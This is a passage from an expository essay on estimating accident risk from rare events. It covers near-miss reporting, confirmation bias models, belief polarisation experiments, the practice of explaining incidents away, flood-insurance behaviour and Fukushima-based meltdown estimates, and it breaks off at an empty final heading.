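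One way to avoid this problem is to grade every event before knowing what follows it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 under its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. For each reactor event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. The commission counts the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

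Suppose damage to a core requires the main cooling pump to fail, the backup pump to fail and the operators to restore cooling too late. The backup fails once in 100 attempts and the operators are too late once in ten. If the main pump fails, the probability of damage is 1 in 1,000. If the backup fails as well, it is 1 in 10, even if the operators then save the reactor. A group of plants that had 20 failures of the main pump alone and two in which the backup also failed would have an expected total of

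$$20\times\frac{1}{1000}+2\times\frac{1}{10}=0.22$$

accidents, although none had happened. The backup's two failures in 22 attempts are informative too. At a rate of 1 in 100, two or more would occur only about one time in 50, so the analysts should suspect that the backup is less reliable than they had assumed.

This method includes events that caused no harm, and analysts grade all events without hindsight. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* makes a similar case for space travel. If only successes and failures are counted, a programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one that has had a single unusual failure. Counting near misses as well would correct that.

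The grades are only as accurate as the model used to calculate them, because a chain of failures that the analysts have not thought of adds nothing to the total. If NASA had graded its O-ring damage with its own erosion formula, it would probably have found a comfortable margin. Precursor analysis suits reactors because engineers know most of the ways cooling can fail. It would be less reliable for a new technology whose possible failures nobody has identified.

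### Getting organisations to notice near misses

Near misses can inform an estimate only if somebody reports them. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only 33% recognised a near miss, while 42% thought it was only a hazard and 25% mistook it for a more serious type of event. About half said they rarely or never reported near misses to the hospital's system. The number of reports in such a hospital is a poor measure of how many near misses it has.

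Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Edward Rogers (2016), in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, used NASA's records of anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 to look for conditions that improve reporting. People reported more near misses when the organisation emphasised safety more and when the project was more important, and each factor changed the effect of the other. BYU News notes that Columbia flew at a time when NASA was reporting few near misses. Because many things in an organisation change over two decades, the researchers also ran laboratory experiments, in which both factors made participants more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

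Short messages may have some effect on how people judge near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, reminded MBA students and NASA managers of their accountability, the project's significance or the need to avoid risk. The reminders made them examine near misses more critically. It is less clear whether such an effect lasts through months of routine work. Madsen argues that managers have to back up talk of safety with action, because employees are good at detecting what their managers really value.

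Better reporting also makes it harder to estimate a danger threshold. If a plant has 25 near misses a year and staff report 40% of them, managers see 10. If a campaign raises reporting to 80%, they see 20, though the plant is no more dangerous. Managers who take the increase as a sign of danger may cut back for no reason, and those who have promised their superiors a falling number may discourage reporting. One remedy is to check the count against evidence that staff cannot easily leave out, such as automatic sensor records or wear on parts that inspectors remove on a fixed schedule.

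## How confirmation bias distorts the reading of incidents

Even complete incident reports need interpretation, and people tend to interpret them in favour of what they already believe. This confirmation bias affects what people look for, how they interpret it and what they remember. Someone who thinks their old car is reliable might ask about its faults only at the owners' club (biased search), blame the cold when the engine stalls (biased interpretation), and later remember the trips that went well but not the breakdown (biased memory). Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, describe the same three forms among political partisans.

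In safety work, biased search can mean choosing tests one expects to pass. *Probative Blindness* describes safety activities that give false assurance to people who believe in them, without making a system safer or improving anyone's understanding of the risk. Suppose safe plants pass an audit 99 times in 100 and unsafe plants pass 95 times in 100. Five independent passes would lower the estimated chance that a plant is unsafe only from 20% to 17%.

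### Wishes and strong priors

Confirmation bias differs from motivated reasoning in that people can show it without wanting their belief to be true. A hypochondriac who reads every ache as a symptom, for example, is confirming a belief that they would love to be rid of. Coppock (2021) explains in *Persuasion in Parallel* that most theories of motivated reasoning assume that people want to be right but also want a certain answer, and distort evidence when the second wish is stronger. In an organisation with a launch date to meet, managers usually want the answer that they already believe. Ending the bonus for launching on time might weaken that wish, but it would not remove a belief that they had formed over twenty flights.

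A strong prior can also look like bias. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) imagines a friend in Berkeley who reports a coyote outside her house. The writer believes her because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she reported a polar bear, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. He trusts the same witness less when her report conflicts with what he already believes, and he doubts that anyone can separate confirmation bias from normal reasoning.

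Justified doubt and confirmation bias become easier to tell apart as reports accumulate. Suppose the chance that a polar bear is in a friend's street is one in a billion. The friend would certainly report a real bear, and would wrongly report one on one day in 100,000. Her report then raises the probability to about 1 in 10,000, so a listener would be right not to believe her. If a second, equally reliable friend independently reported the bear, the probability would rise to about 91%. A biased listener would find a reason to discount each friend and be no closer to believing in the bear after ten reports. A safety manager may therefore be reasoning well when dismissing one alarming report, but probably not when dismissing the tenth just as readily.

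### How a wrong belief can last for ever

In *First Impressions Matter* (1999), Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag model a person choosing between two hypotheses, which here could be that an actor's present level is safe or that it is dangerous. The actor begins undecided and receives a series of signals, each correct with probability $\theta$. Once it favours one hypothesis, it misreads each contrary signal as supportive with probability $q$. It doesn't know it does this, and it applies Bayes' rule to the signals it thinks it saw.

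Suppose the level is dangerous but the actor believes it is safe. The actor sees reassurance when a signal is wrong, with probability $1-\theta$, or when it misreads a correct warning, with probability $q\theta$. It recognises a warning with probability $(1-q)\theta$. Its confidence grows on average if reassurance is more common:

$$(1-\theta)+q\theta>(1-q)\theta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q>1-\frac{1}{2\theta}$$

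If signals are right 75% of the time ($\theta = 0.75$), the critical value is one third. Out of 100 signals, 75 are warnings and 25 are reassuring. An actor that misreads a third of the warnings as reassuring sees 50 of each, so the evidence looks balanced. If it misreads more than a third, the wrong belief can last forever. Less bias is enough to cause this when signals are weaker. If they are right only 55% of the time, the critical value is 9%.

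Above the critical value, an actor can settle on the wrong answer permanently. If $\theta$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 0.5, an actor that starts undecided has about a 13% chance of doing so. Below the critical value, the actor always discovers the truth eventually. Unlike an actor whose model leaves the truth out, this one never gives the truth zero probability, but it fails to consider that it might be misreading the signals.

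The same thing can happen with the incident rates used earlier, 2% a period below the threshold and 10% above it. One incident offsets about 19 quiet periods, so an actor grows more confident that it is below the threshold as long as it recognises fewer than about one incident in every 20 periods. An actor above the threshold has an average of two incidents in 20 periods. If it dismisses just over half of them as non-events, it will still become more and more certain that it is below the threshold.

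Outsiders who know about the bias should discount the actor's confidence. Suppose again that $\theta$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 0.5, and that the actor has read all of its first five signals as reassuring. It will be 99.6% sure that the level is safe. But once it believes this, it reads 87.5% of signals as reassuring if the level is safe and 62.5% if it is dangerous. Each reading after the first therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, not 3, and outsiders should be only 92% sure. A warning that the actor accepts keeps its full ratio of 3, because an actor that believes it is safe never misreads a reassuring signal as a warning. If an organisation that usually explains incidents away admits that one was serious, outsiders should give the admission its full weight.

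Early signals matter most, because they determine which later ones the actor will misread. *First Impression Bias* reports a similar pattern among professional share analysts. If a firm had done particularly well in the year before an analyst began to follow it, the analyst later issued optimistic earnings forecasts. A bad year led to pessimistic forecasts, and this effect was larger and lasted longer. If operators behave the same way, a lucky first year at a new level would make them overconfident, and an unlucky one would affect them even more.

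### Ambiguous incidents that people record as clear ones

Rabin and Schrag's actor misreads signals that have a definite meaning, but many incidents are ambiguous. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) models people who interpret each ambiguous signal according to their current belief and then update as if the interpretation were the evidence, so the belief counts twice.

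Suppose one inspector thinks there is a 60% chance that a plant is safe, and another thinks 40%. The plant then has three incidents of a kind equally likely at safe and unsafe plants, so neither inspector should change their estimate. But the first records each incident as a harmless fault, and the second records each as a warning. If both update on their own records with a likelihood ratio of 3 per incident, they end up at about 98% and 2%. Their disagreement has grown from 20 percentage points to about 95, even though they saw the same incidents.

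Keeping only the interpretation also makes the error hard to undo. If two clear warnings arrive next, the first inspector's estimate falls only to 82%. If the inspector had started at the same 60% but left the three incidents as ambiguous, it would fall to 14%. *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (Fryer et al., 2013) argues that the shortcut saves effort and is the best rule for people who care little enough about the future. An operator that expects to run a plant for forty years is not in that position. It should record what happened separately from the investigators' interpretation, so that later readers can reinterpret the events.

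Fryer and colleagues tested the model online by asking people to interpret summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. The results were consistent with the model. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found support for a similar idea in an experiment on financial advice, where clients' confirmation bias reinforced their first impressions of an adviser.

### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment on the subject is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979). They chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from a class survey of 151 Stanford students. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods and some criticisms. They used scales from −8 to 8 to rate each study and report how their views had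 changed.

Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduce the results. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect as 3.2 points more convincing than the other study, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. After reading both, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 118 people online, the biased ratings reappeared, with differences of 4.1 and 2.2 points, and supporters and opponents again reported moving further apart. But they argue that the original design couldn't show that the evidence caused this, because everyone read the same two studies, with no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Earlier replications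 that compared people's views before and after, rather than asking how they had changed, had also failed to find the groups moving apart.

Coppock's book extends this to many other experiments and concludes that people on opposite sides respond to new information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. *Confronting Core Issues* suggests that such studies may fail to find polarisation because participants don't care enough about the issues. An engineer who has spent ten years on a design may well care more about its safety than a survey participant cares about the minimum wage.

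The size of an actor's response to a signal matters as well as its direction. An actor in Rabin and Schrag's model that misreads 40% of warnings still moves, on average, towards the truth after each warning. But out of 100 signals it recognises 45 as warnings and reads the other 55 as reassurances, so its wrong belief grows. This should not happen if Coppock is right that responses are about equal in size, but *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* found unequal responses. People who strongly believed in man-made climate change revised their beliefs far more after unexpectedly bad news about future warming than after unexpectedly good news, and doubters did the opposite. A mixture of good and bad news could therefore move the two groups' beliefs further apart.

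*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes an experiment by Scott Plous (1991) in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was not.

People reacted similarly to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, later inquiries supported both sides. Staff had been badly trained and supervised, as critics noted, but the safeguards had confined the damage to the plant. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that supporters such as the physicist Edward Teller saw the accident as proof that operators could contain the effects of such events.

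### When it is reasonable to move apart

Jern and colleagues argue that two people whose beliefs diverge after seeing the same evidence may both be reasoning correctly. If they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must update their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors. But their beliefs can diverge if they disagree about some third factor that affects what the evidence means.

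In one example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it doesn't. She assumes that 90% of studies find the truth when the experts are right, but only half do when they are wrong. She then reads one study on each side. Conflicting results are more likely if the experts are wrong, and Alice thinks they probably disagree with her, so her confidence should rise to about 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite views, should fall from 20% to about 12%. An operator that considers its regulator too cautious could use the same reasoning to treat mixed evidence as support for its own view.

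Jern and colleagues suggest that participants in the Plous study may have had different ideas of what a safe plant is like. Suppose supporters think that safe and unsafe plants break down in 10% of years, and that safe plants contain 95% of breakdowns while unsafe plants contain half. A contained breakdown is then 1.9 times as likely at a safe plant as at an unsafe one. Suppose opponents agree about unsafe plants but think that safe plants break down in only 1% of years and always contain the damage. For them, a contained breakdown is five times as likely at an unsafe plant as at a safe one. Given their assumptions, both groups are right to become more certain after a contained breakdown, but at least one group is wrong about how often safe plants break down. Records from many plants could show which.

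To test whether people reason this way, the researchers gave 417 people a chart showing how common four diseases were, then two contradictory test results for a patient. They also asked some participants which test was more likely to be accurate. In one version, the chart gave people good reason to dismiss one result and become more certain of their first diagnosis. Of those asked about accuracy, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. In another version, the results should have made people less certain, and 63% did become less certain, compared with 39%. Many people did not respond as the theory required, but the differences show that participants weren't simply defending their first answer.

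The researchers do not claim that people in the earlier experiments were reasoning correctly, only that the results cannot rule it out. Similarly, two safety teams that disagree more after an incident than before it may both be reasoning correctly. To tell whether they are, an observer would have to know what each team assumed and whether it did so before the incident or only afterwards.

### Explaining incidents away

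People often discount a safety incident by attributing it to a specific cause, such as an operator's error, a contractor's mistake or a fault already fixed. These explanations can be correct. Ordinary faults, such as the bad weld in the earlier example, cause incidents in 1.8% of periods on both sides of the threshold, so an incident caused by one is no evidence that the actor has crossed it.

But investigators can find an operator's error after almost any incident, because operators rarely follow every procedure. Suppose they would also blame the operator for half of the incidents that had no ordinary cause. Incidents blamed on operator error then occur in 1.9% of periods below the threshold and 5.9% of periods above it. The likelihood ratio is about 3.1, so one such incident should raise the estimated probability of being above the threshold from 20% to 44%. To judge how much weight to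 give the verdict, an actor has to estimate how often investigators would have reached it if the level of the activity had been the real cause.

Moore, Morris and Sim (1998), in *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy*, suggest why investigators reach this verdict so readily. When people imagine how a small change to an earlier event could have prevented an accident, they tend to choose a human action. In three studies, this led them to recommend changing people's behaviour and neglect other remedies. *Perspectives on Human Error* gives the example of Kinnebrook, an assistant astronomer whose superior dismissed him because their observations differed. The astronomer Bessel later found wide differences among observers in general. The method required them to combine what they heard with what they saw, which was just as hard after Kinnebrook's dismissal.

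An actor should be suspicious when each of a series of incidents is explained away separately. Suppose an actor has five incidents in 50 periods, and investigators attribute each one to a different ordinary fault. If the actor accepts all five verdicts, it is left with 45 quiet periods, and its estimate of the probability that it is above the threshold falls from 20% to about 0.5%. Yet if ordinary faults cause incidents in only 1.8% of periods, they would cause five or more in 50 periods only about one time in 500. If the actor is above the threshold and investigators would also explain away half of the incidents that ordinary faults did not cause, five or more such verdicts would occur about one time in six. Under that assumption about the investigators, the estimate should rise to 61%. Ordinary faults may also be more common than the actor thought, which would be a reason to examine its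 maintenance.

An actor that dismisses old incidents because the problem is "already fixed" can make a different error by still counting the quiet periods from before the fix. A fix that makes the old incidents less relevant to future risk also makes those quiet periods less relevant. Suppose an actor initially puts the probability of being above the threshold at 20%, then records six incidents in 100 periods. The full record raises its estimate to 57%. If a redesign has made the whole record irrelevant, the estimate should stay at 20%. If the actor discards the six incidents but keeps the 94 quiet periods, its estimate falls below one in 10,000.

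Perrow lists the responses to Three Mile Island: a new training programme, better equipment at plants of the same make, a modified design and a reprimand for the utility. He considers these steps useful but minor. Each addressed a specific cause, which left open whether plants of this kind would keep having accidents from causes nobody had yet identified.

### Deciding beforehand what an incident would mean

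One remedy is for people to write down, before they know the outcome, how probable each outcome would be if the level were safe and if it were dangerous. This stops them from choosing the figures to suit the outcome, though supporters and opponents of nuclear power could still reasonably write down different figures.

It also exposes beliefs that no outcome could weaken. If a contained breakdown would make supporters more confident, the other two possible outcomes, a year without a breakdown and a breakdown that escapes containment, must on average make them less confident. Someone who expects all three to be reassuring has made a mistake, and can discover it before anything happens.

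A written rule can also limit excuses. An actor moving to a new level might state that it expects two incidents in the next 100 periods and will go back down after six, whatever their causes. It would go back down unnecessarily about 1.5% of the time if the true rate is 2% per period, and would go back down about 94% of the time if the true rate is 10%. Investigators could still look for the cause of each incident, but their findings would not affect the count.

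The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from outside safety work. In a 1984 version of the death penalty experiment, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston told some participants to be as unbiased as possible, but this did not help. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this reduced the bias. Writing down a standard in advance has a similar purpose, because nobody yet knows which side the standard will favour.

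Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other changes over those years may explain part of the fall, but we would expect such a fall if researchers in the earlier trials had chosen which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results.

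A written standard is only useful if the evidence could fail to meet it. If the actor had set its limit at 20 incidents instead of six, it would retreat in only about one in 500 cases where it was above the threshold. It could follow that rule and learn almost nothing. Anyone reviewing such a rule should therefore ask how likely it is to trigger a retreat if the level is dangerous.

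## Why learning from rare accidents is slow, fades or stops

An actor that reads every incident fairly may still learn very little, because serious accidents are rare. If each trial has the same chance $p$ of failing, the probability of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a record one time in 20 is

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of runs without a failure gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. An actor would need 30,000 clean runs to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger gave a bound of about 12%, so that record alone could not rule out a loss rate of one in ten flights.

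The bound is not the best estimate of the rate. For that, Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, describe a rule that goes back to Laplace. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the estimate is

$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}$$

where $t$ is the estimate the actor started with and $s$ is the number of trials that this first estimate is worth. Laplace took $t=1/2$ and $s=2$. After 300 clean runs his version gives 0.33%, and a failure on the next run doubles it to 0.66%. If engineers had calculated a rate of 1 in 1,000 beforehand, and the actor trusted their figure as much as 10,000 trials, the same failure would raise the estimate only from 0.097% to 0.107%. How far a first accident should move an estimate therefore depends mostly on how much the actor trusted its calculations before the accident.

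### Learning from one's own experience

If many people each try something 20 times, and each try has a 1% chance of harm, about 82% of them will never see the harm. The other 18% will see it at least once, so the harm rate in their own records will be 5% or more, and nobody's record will show the true rate.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one for real money. In one problem, the choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who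 sampled the outcomes.

The students sampled little, pressing the two buttons a median of 15 times in total per problem. Over all six problems, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent results also influenced choices more. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. Because a rare event is seldom recent, this habit would make people neglect it even after sampling enough to know how often it happens.

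Researchers disagree about how much of the tendency to underweight rare events is psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, cite an argument by Fox and Hadar (2006) that people see too few rare events in small samples. If that were the whole explanation, giving operators a larger, pooled record would solve the problem. If people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen, operators would need to work from a calculated rate instead of their impression of the record.

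Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the two ways of learning may explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccination. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while few doctors have seen it happen. An engineer who reads failure statistics and an operator who has run the same machine for ten years may disagree for the same reason.

Statistics don't always change people's minds. *Individual Updating of Subjective Probability of Homicide Victimization* (Carvalho, André and Costa, 2023) analysed a survey of 4,030 residents of Fortaleza, Brazil. Interviewers asked people for their chance of becoming a homicide victim within a year, then told them the official rate. The average first answer was 943 times that rate, but 95% of people kept their answer. Carvalho and colleagues argue that this may be reasonable if people don't trust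 the official rate. People were more likely to revise their answer when the interviewer was better educated, which fits that explanation.

### When an actor stops sampling

Bad luck early on can end learning. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Someone who avoids whatever went badly gets no further evidence about it. If the bad result was only bad luck, they never find out, whereas a lucky good result encourages further trials, which tend to correct the false impression it gave.

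This can happen even to someone who learns as well as possible. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2018) describes a fox that comes across a series of burrows. Each contains either a rabbit, worth 1 to the fox, or a badger, worth −1. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good places and three quarters in bad ones, and the fox starts out considering both kinds of place equally likely. It learns nothing from a burrow it walks past, but each badger it finds triples the odds that the place is bad, and each rabbit cuts those odds to a third.

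After one badger, the fox is 75% sure that the place is bad. It should still dig again, despite the expected loss, because what it learns may be useful for years. Once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, it is 90% sure and should stop digging permanently. Meacham and Bergstrom calculate that, after 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good places wrongly believe that the place is probably bad, while 0.2% of foxes in bad places make the opposite mistake.

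The 11.1% is the chance, $(1/3)^2$ or one in nine, that a fox in a good place ever gets two badgers ahead and gives up. If good and bad places are equally common, nine out of ten foxes that give up are right to, so their 90% confidence is exactly justified. If foxes waited until they were three badgers ahead, those in good places would give up only one time in 27. But those in bad places would need two more digs on average, each with an expected loss of 0.5. Meacham and Bergstrom found that any rule more optimistic than giving up at two badgers ahead loses more than it gains.

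An actor near a danger threshold faces a similar choice after an incident. In the earlier example, the actor still had a 44% chance of being below the threshold after an incident. If it retreats permanently and never investigates, its caution becomes self-confirming. Retreating may still be the best decision, as it is for the fox, but the incident-free years that follow are not evidence that the retreat was necessary.

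Overconfident foxes in the model keep digging and soon discover their mistake, but only because they notice every badger at once and badgers never kill them. Suppose instead that an actor is above the threshold, believes it is safe, and has a 1% chance of catastrophe in each period, with no smaller incidents. After 100 periods, 37% of such actors would still have a clean record and would be more confident than when they started. The others would have discovered their mistake only through the catastrophe. If harm were delayed, clean records would last longer. Continued activity corrects overconfidence only where harm is visible and survivable, which is a reason to look for tests in which any harm would be both before moving to a higher level.

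### Flood insurance after a flood

Floods are rare for any one household, but American homeowners can look up decades of flood records and detailed risk maps. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) used flood insurance to study how homeowners respond to a new flood. They decide each year whether to buy the insurance, and the federal government sets the price, which doesn't change when a home floods. Gallagher compared communities before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007, allowing for each community's geography and for trends in its state.

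The number of flood insurance policies per person was flat before a flood, rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The same rise and fall followed when another flood hit the same community. The response was no larger after floods that did more damage.

To see whether homeowners were using the whole record, Gallagher compared their behaviour with a formula for the estimated chance of a flood:

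$$\frac{\alpha+\sum_s y_s\,\delta^{\,t-s}}{\alpha+\beta+\sum_s \delta^{\,t-s}}$$

Here $y_s$ is 1 if there was a flood in year $s$ and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the present year, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the homeowner's initial belief. The weight $\delta$ is 1 if an old flood counts as much as a new one, and less than 1 if the homeowner discounts the past.

If a town has had five floods in 50 years and we ignore the initial belief, another flood raises the estimate from 10% to 11.8% with $\delta=1$. With $\delta=0.8$, a homeowner's estimate would jump from 10% to 28%, then fall below 4% after nine years without a flood. If the true risk is 10%, this homeowner overestimates it for about four years after the flood and underestimates it from then until the next one. Gallagher found that the formula with $\delta=1$ could not match both the size of the jump in insurance and the speed of the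 decline, and that the best fit always had $\delta$ below 1.

Insurance may have fallen back because people moved, rather than because homeowners forgot the floods. On average, 5.5% of a county's population moved each year, so some of the people buying insurance had not lived through the earlier floods. If newcomers consider only the years since they arrived, a community will respond less to past floods as its population changes. Gallagher found that a model with this assumption could also match the data, and that insurance fell back faster in growing communities. But the explanation also predicts that counties with more people moving in would respond more strongly to a flood, and they did not. A third possibility is that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, without estimating a probability.

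Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a cluster of cancers that all appeared within three years, where people did use the whole record. Flood records cover decades, and homeowners seem less able to use information that old, even when a map summarises it.

Gallagher suggests that insurance contracts that last several years or renew automatically could preserve the decision people make just after a flood. That would help people who are underinsured, although most homeowners pay 30–40% more for insurance than their expected damage, and some may buy too much while they are still alarmed. Underinsurance seems to be the more common problem. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of properties exposed to flooding in the United States have no flood insurance.

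### How far Fukushima should move an estimate

Giving less weight to older events is a mistake if the risk has stayed the same, as Gallagher assumes for floods. But nuclear reactors and how they are operated have changed a great deal since the 1950s, so an old accident may be weak evidence about a modern plant, and it is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) estimated the rate of core meltdowns before and after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. They counted ten meltdowns in almost 15,000 reactor-years of operation since 1955, treating the three reactors at Fukushima as one accident. The table gives their estimates under four models.

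| Model | Meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, 2010 | The same, 2011 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8% |
| Constant rate, with an engineering estimate as the prior | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8% |
| Rate that falls steadily over time | 0.10 | 0.32 | 230% |
| Older years count for less | 0.44 | 19.5 | about 4,300% |

In the first model, Fukushima is the tenth accident in a long record, so it barely changes the estimated accident rate. But that model fits the record badly. At its average rate, a fleet of about 430 reactors should have had five or six meltdowns between 1990 and 2010. There were none, which had a less than 1% chance of happening under that model. The third model allows for improving safety, so it gives a much lower rate before Fukushima and makes the accident more surprising.

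In the fourth model, each year counts for 81% as much as the year after it. The table's figure for this model is doubtful, because it would mean a meltdown somewhere in the world every 14 months, and the paper's abstract gives a tenfold increase. A rough calculation supports the abstract. With 433 reactors, the weighted years add up to about 2,300 reactor-years. One accident in that time is 4.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, about ten times the 2010 estimate.

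Even a tenfold increase would fade, because an accident that keeps 81% of its weight each year loses half of it in less than three and a half years. A regulator that relied on this model would therefore become alarmed and then relax, much as the homeowners did. The published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), also finds a larger increase when older years count for less. It reports that the case for such a model is stronger when the data include less serious accidents, because the simpler models' assumption that accidents are independent then fails.

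A better way to choose the weights is to ask what the accident revealed. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that Fukushima revealed a dangerous site and weak regulation, as well as a 1960s reactor that could not withstand a giant wave. Evidence of waves higher than ten metres in the area had emerged in the 1980s, but the operator and the Japanese regulator ignored it. The reactor's vulnerability alone would be weak evidence about new reactors elsewhere. But other countries may also have plants on dangerous sites and weak regulators, and a new reactor design would not correct either problem.

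Bizet and Lévêque make a similar point about engineering calculations, which assume that operators comply with every safety standard and that engineers have thought of every way a plant can fail. They give a calculated rate of one large release of radioactivity per ten million reactor-years for a modern European design, and an observed rate of about one per 10,000. Better design may explain some of the gap. But an accident caused by poor compliance is evidence against the assumption of full compliance, so an actor should add it to the count and also give the calculation less weight.

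People can also overstate the risk implied by past accidents. Two months after the Fukushima accident, an article by Dessus and Laponche in a French newspaper put the risk of a nuclear accident within 30 years at nearly 50% in France and more than 100% in the European Union. They had divided four damaged reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by the number of reactors and by 30. This gives an expected number of accidents, which can exceed 1, rather than a probability. With 1.2 accidents expected in the European Union, the chance of at least one would be about 71%. Counting Fukushima as one accident would reduce it to about 46%, and even that assumes reactors have not become safer.

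### Organisations that learn and then forget

Organisations may remember accidents better than households do, since they keep records and employ people to study them. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They concluded that these organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the knowledge from failures lasted longer.

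University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) compares NASA's responses to two shuttle flights. When a piece of insulation damaged a booster on a flight of Atlantis, the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow up. After insulation destroyed Columbia, NASA stopped shuttle flights and investigators recommended 29 changes. The investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

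The statistical evidence for learning from failure is weaker than it looks. A common method uses the total numbers of past successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this method, and tests it on simulated organisations that learn nothing and fail at random 1% of the time. The method produced statistically significant effects of past results in close to half of these simulations, although chance alone should produce them in only about 5%.

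One reason is that each stretch between two failures is a run of successes ending in a failure, so the failure always comes when the stretch's count of successes is highest. The method therefore estimates that successes make failure more likely and, as a result, that past failures make it less likely. The paper did not reanalyse the rocket data, and it notes that additional controls can weaken the problem. With a better method, it found no direct evidence that liver transplant teams learned from failed operations. In some tests, a failed operation made another failure more likely.

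Even when an organisation learns, the effect may fade. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error leads a firm to focus more on safety and less on other aims, such as efficiency and innovation, but that those aims later draw its focus back. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) contrasts this cycle with the earlier view that organisations either learn from their mistakes or don't.

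*After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study of 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004. According to the article, a serious drug error led firms to run larger clinical trials and publish more about the results. Over time, the press and the public lost interest, new products and cost cuts came to seem more urgent, and the firms' success in preventing another error gave them a false sense of security.

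That last step is a mistake in updating. If a firm has a 10% chance of a serious error each year, and larger trials reduce it to 2%, the firm has about a 90% chance of going five years without an error while the trials continue. That chance would be the same if the firm's drugs had become safer, with a 2% annual risk, and the trials made no difference. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the five years without an error are no evidence for cutting the trials. A manager who cuts them may return the firm to a 10% annual risk. The firm could test the two explanations by counting the dangerous side effects that the larger trials caught and smaller ones would have missed.

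Learning about one danger can also take attention away from others. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures caused by human error attract so much attention that organisations neglect other causes. Failures from human error then become rarer, while failures from other causes become more common. An organisation that tracked only the kind of accident it had just suffered would see its record improve, even if its total risk had not changed.

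### Evidence from those who did not survive

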